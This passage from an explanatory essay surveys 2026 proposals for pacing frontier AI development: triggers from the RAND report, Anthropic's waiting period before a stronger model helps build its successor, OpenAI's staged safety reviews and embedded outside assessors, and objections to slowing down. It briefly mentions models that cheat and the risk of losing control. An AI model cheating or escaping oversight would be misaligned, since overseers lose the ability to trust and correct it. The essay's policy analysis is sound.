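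Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues apply the same idea to governments in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. They compare advanced AI to a crisis over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They suggest reconsidering any plan that assumes slow progress if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

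Both triggers could be close to being met. If the time horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since February, it is now around 80 hours, or two working weeks, though only at a 50% success rate. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its research, though leading research isn't quite the same as automating it.

Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. It could be 39 hours at one annual test, just under the trigger in the earlier example, and 390 hours at the next, well past the level people feared.

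### Proposals to slow or stage development

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to give people more time. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier ...". The letter had 1,224 signatures, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

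The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The wording probably made the letter easier to sign, but it also left open who would decide when to slow down and on what evidence.

In his September essay, Amodei argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can act as agents, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, he thinks even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

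Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

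The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes that the law set the wait at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is voluntarily starting with 14. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The 14-day wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

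Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one does. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would take them about 12 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait delays them by about two days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 15 days. If the new model would double the pace of research, the delays would be 7 and 45 days.

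So the company loses little by waiting after a routine update and more after a big improvement, when people most need time to examine the model. The wait could be especially useful after a jump, since the company would have a chance to notice the jump before the new model began building its successor. Anthropic's commitment covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so its safety researchers could use the new model immediately.

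OpenAI has focused on controlling each stage of a model's development. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to be a full "safety case", an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

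In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, staff use and release to customers. A new model starts in an isolated environment and must pass a review before each wider stage. The review before staff use matters most if progress is accelerating, because a model can speed up AI research inside the company months before the public sees it.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has passed a threshold. Anthropic has said that it may soon reach its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of its earlier pace. But Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading METR's assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

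METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a range that included 2. METR also used a different baseline from Anthropic's, so both readings are defensible. A company could avoid such disputes by acting when the top of the range passes the threshold, but it would then sometimes act too early.

### Objections to slowing down

A common objection is that no company can risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would be better off if all slowed down but is afraid to go first. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

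That support is uncertain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that US legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may push a bill through, but the White House might oppose it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

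Some opponents see the proposals as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei has acknowledged facing the accusation before. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position is attractive to the companies in front, and critics can cite his September essay, which says coordinated pacing would give leading developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

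Some rules favor established companies more than others. Audits and risk assessments can cost a small company almost as much as a large one, so they may well protect established companies unless the law exempts smaller developers. A waiting period for models more capable than any existing one mostly restricts the leading companies and gives the others time to catch up.

Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to slowing down to 85. If the level of AI he fears is six generations of Claude away, as he supposes, six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because research continues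 with the older models. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months at most.

Slowing down could also leave people without the AI they need for defence. Pachocki considers this the best argument for quickly training much smarter models, which could secure important computer systems before attackers get comparable AI. But he says it doesn't excuse recklessness. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

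### Preparing for all three possibilities

Placing outside assessors inside AI companies makes sense whatever shape progress takes. They can measure gradual progress more accurately, notice a jump before the public does and report an acceleration without waiting for the next release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes a pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Such assessors are less useful to people outside the company if it redacts their most important evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's.

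Companies can also track how much of their research AI does, which Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant early sign of rapid gains and possible jumps. They want companies to measure it in a standard way, so the figures are ready to share if coordination becomes necessary. A company may be reluctant to go first, because publishing a high figure could alarm regulators.

Containing every new model during training also helps in all three cases. So does what Shah and colleagues call an "anytime" approach to safety, which favours safeguards developers can quickly add to their current methods over research that may take many years to produce results.

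MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting early on anything that only slow institutions can do. Governments could remove rules that make it hard for their own staff to use advanced AI, and could pass laws to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power. Other preparations can wait for evidence. Sarma and colleagues think policies for workers can respond to job losses as they appear, but safety measures have to respond to what AI can do, before harm occurs.

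Measures that make sense only if a jump is coming have the greatest downsides. Withholding a model that turns out to be safe deprives people of its benefits, and every false alarm makes the next warning less convincing. Amodei, who wants to slow down, illustrates the harm delay can do with the death of his father from a disease that became curable only a few years later.

Rough arithmetic can show how much it is worth spending. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance of a jump worth at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research. Suppose such a jump would cause $200 billion of damage if nobody had prepared, and preparation would prevent half of it. The expected saving is

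0.10 × 0.5 × $200 billion = $10 billion

With a 1% chance of a jump, it would be $1 billion. Either sum would pay for a lot of security work and outside testing, but not for a long halt in an industry whose revenue is already many times larger, unless the potential damage were far greater than $200 billion. People who think a jump could make humanity lose control of its future believe the potential damage is that large, and for them even a 1% chance would justify stopping. Most others would need a different reason to slow down, such as evidence that safety research can't keep up with accelerating progress.
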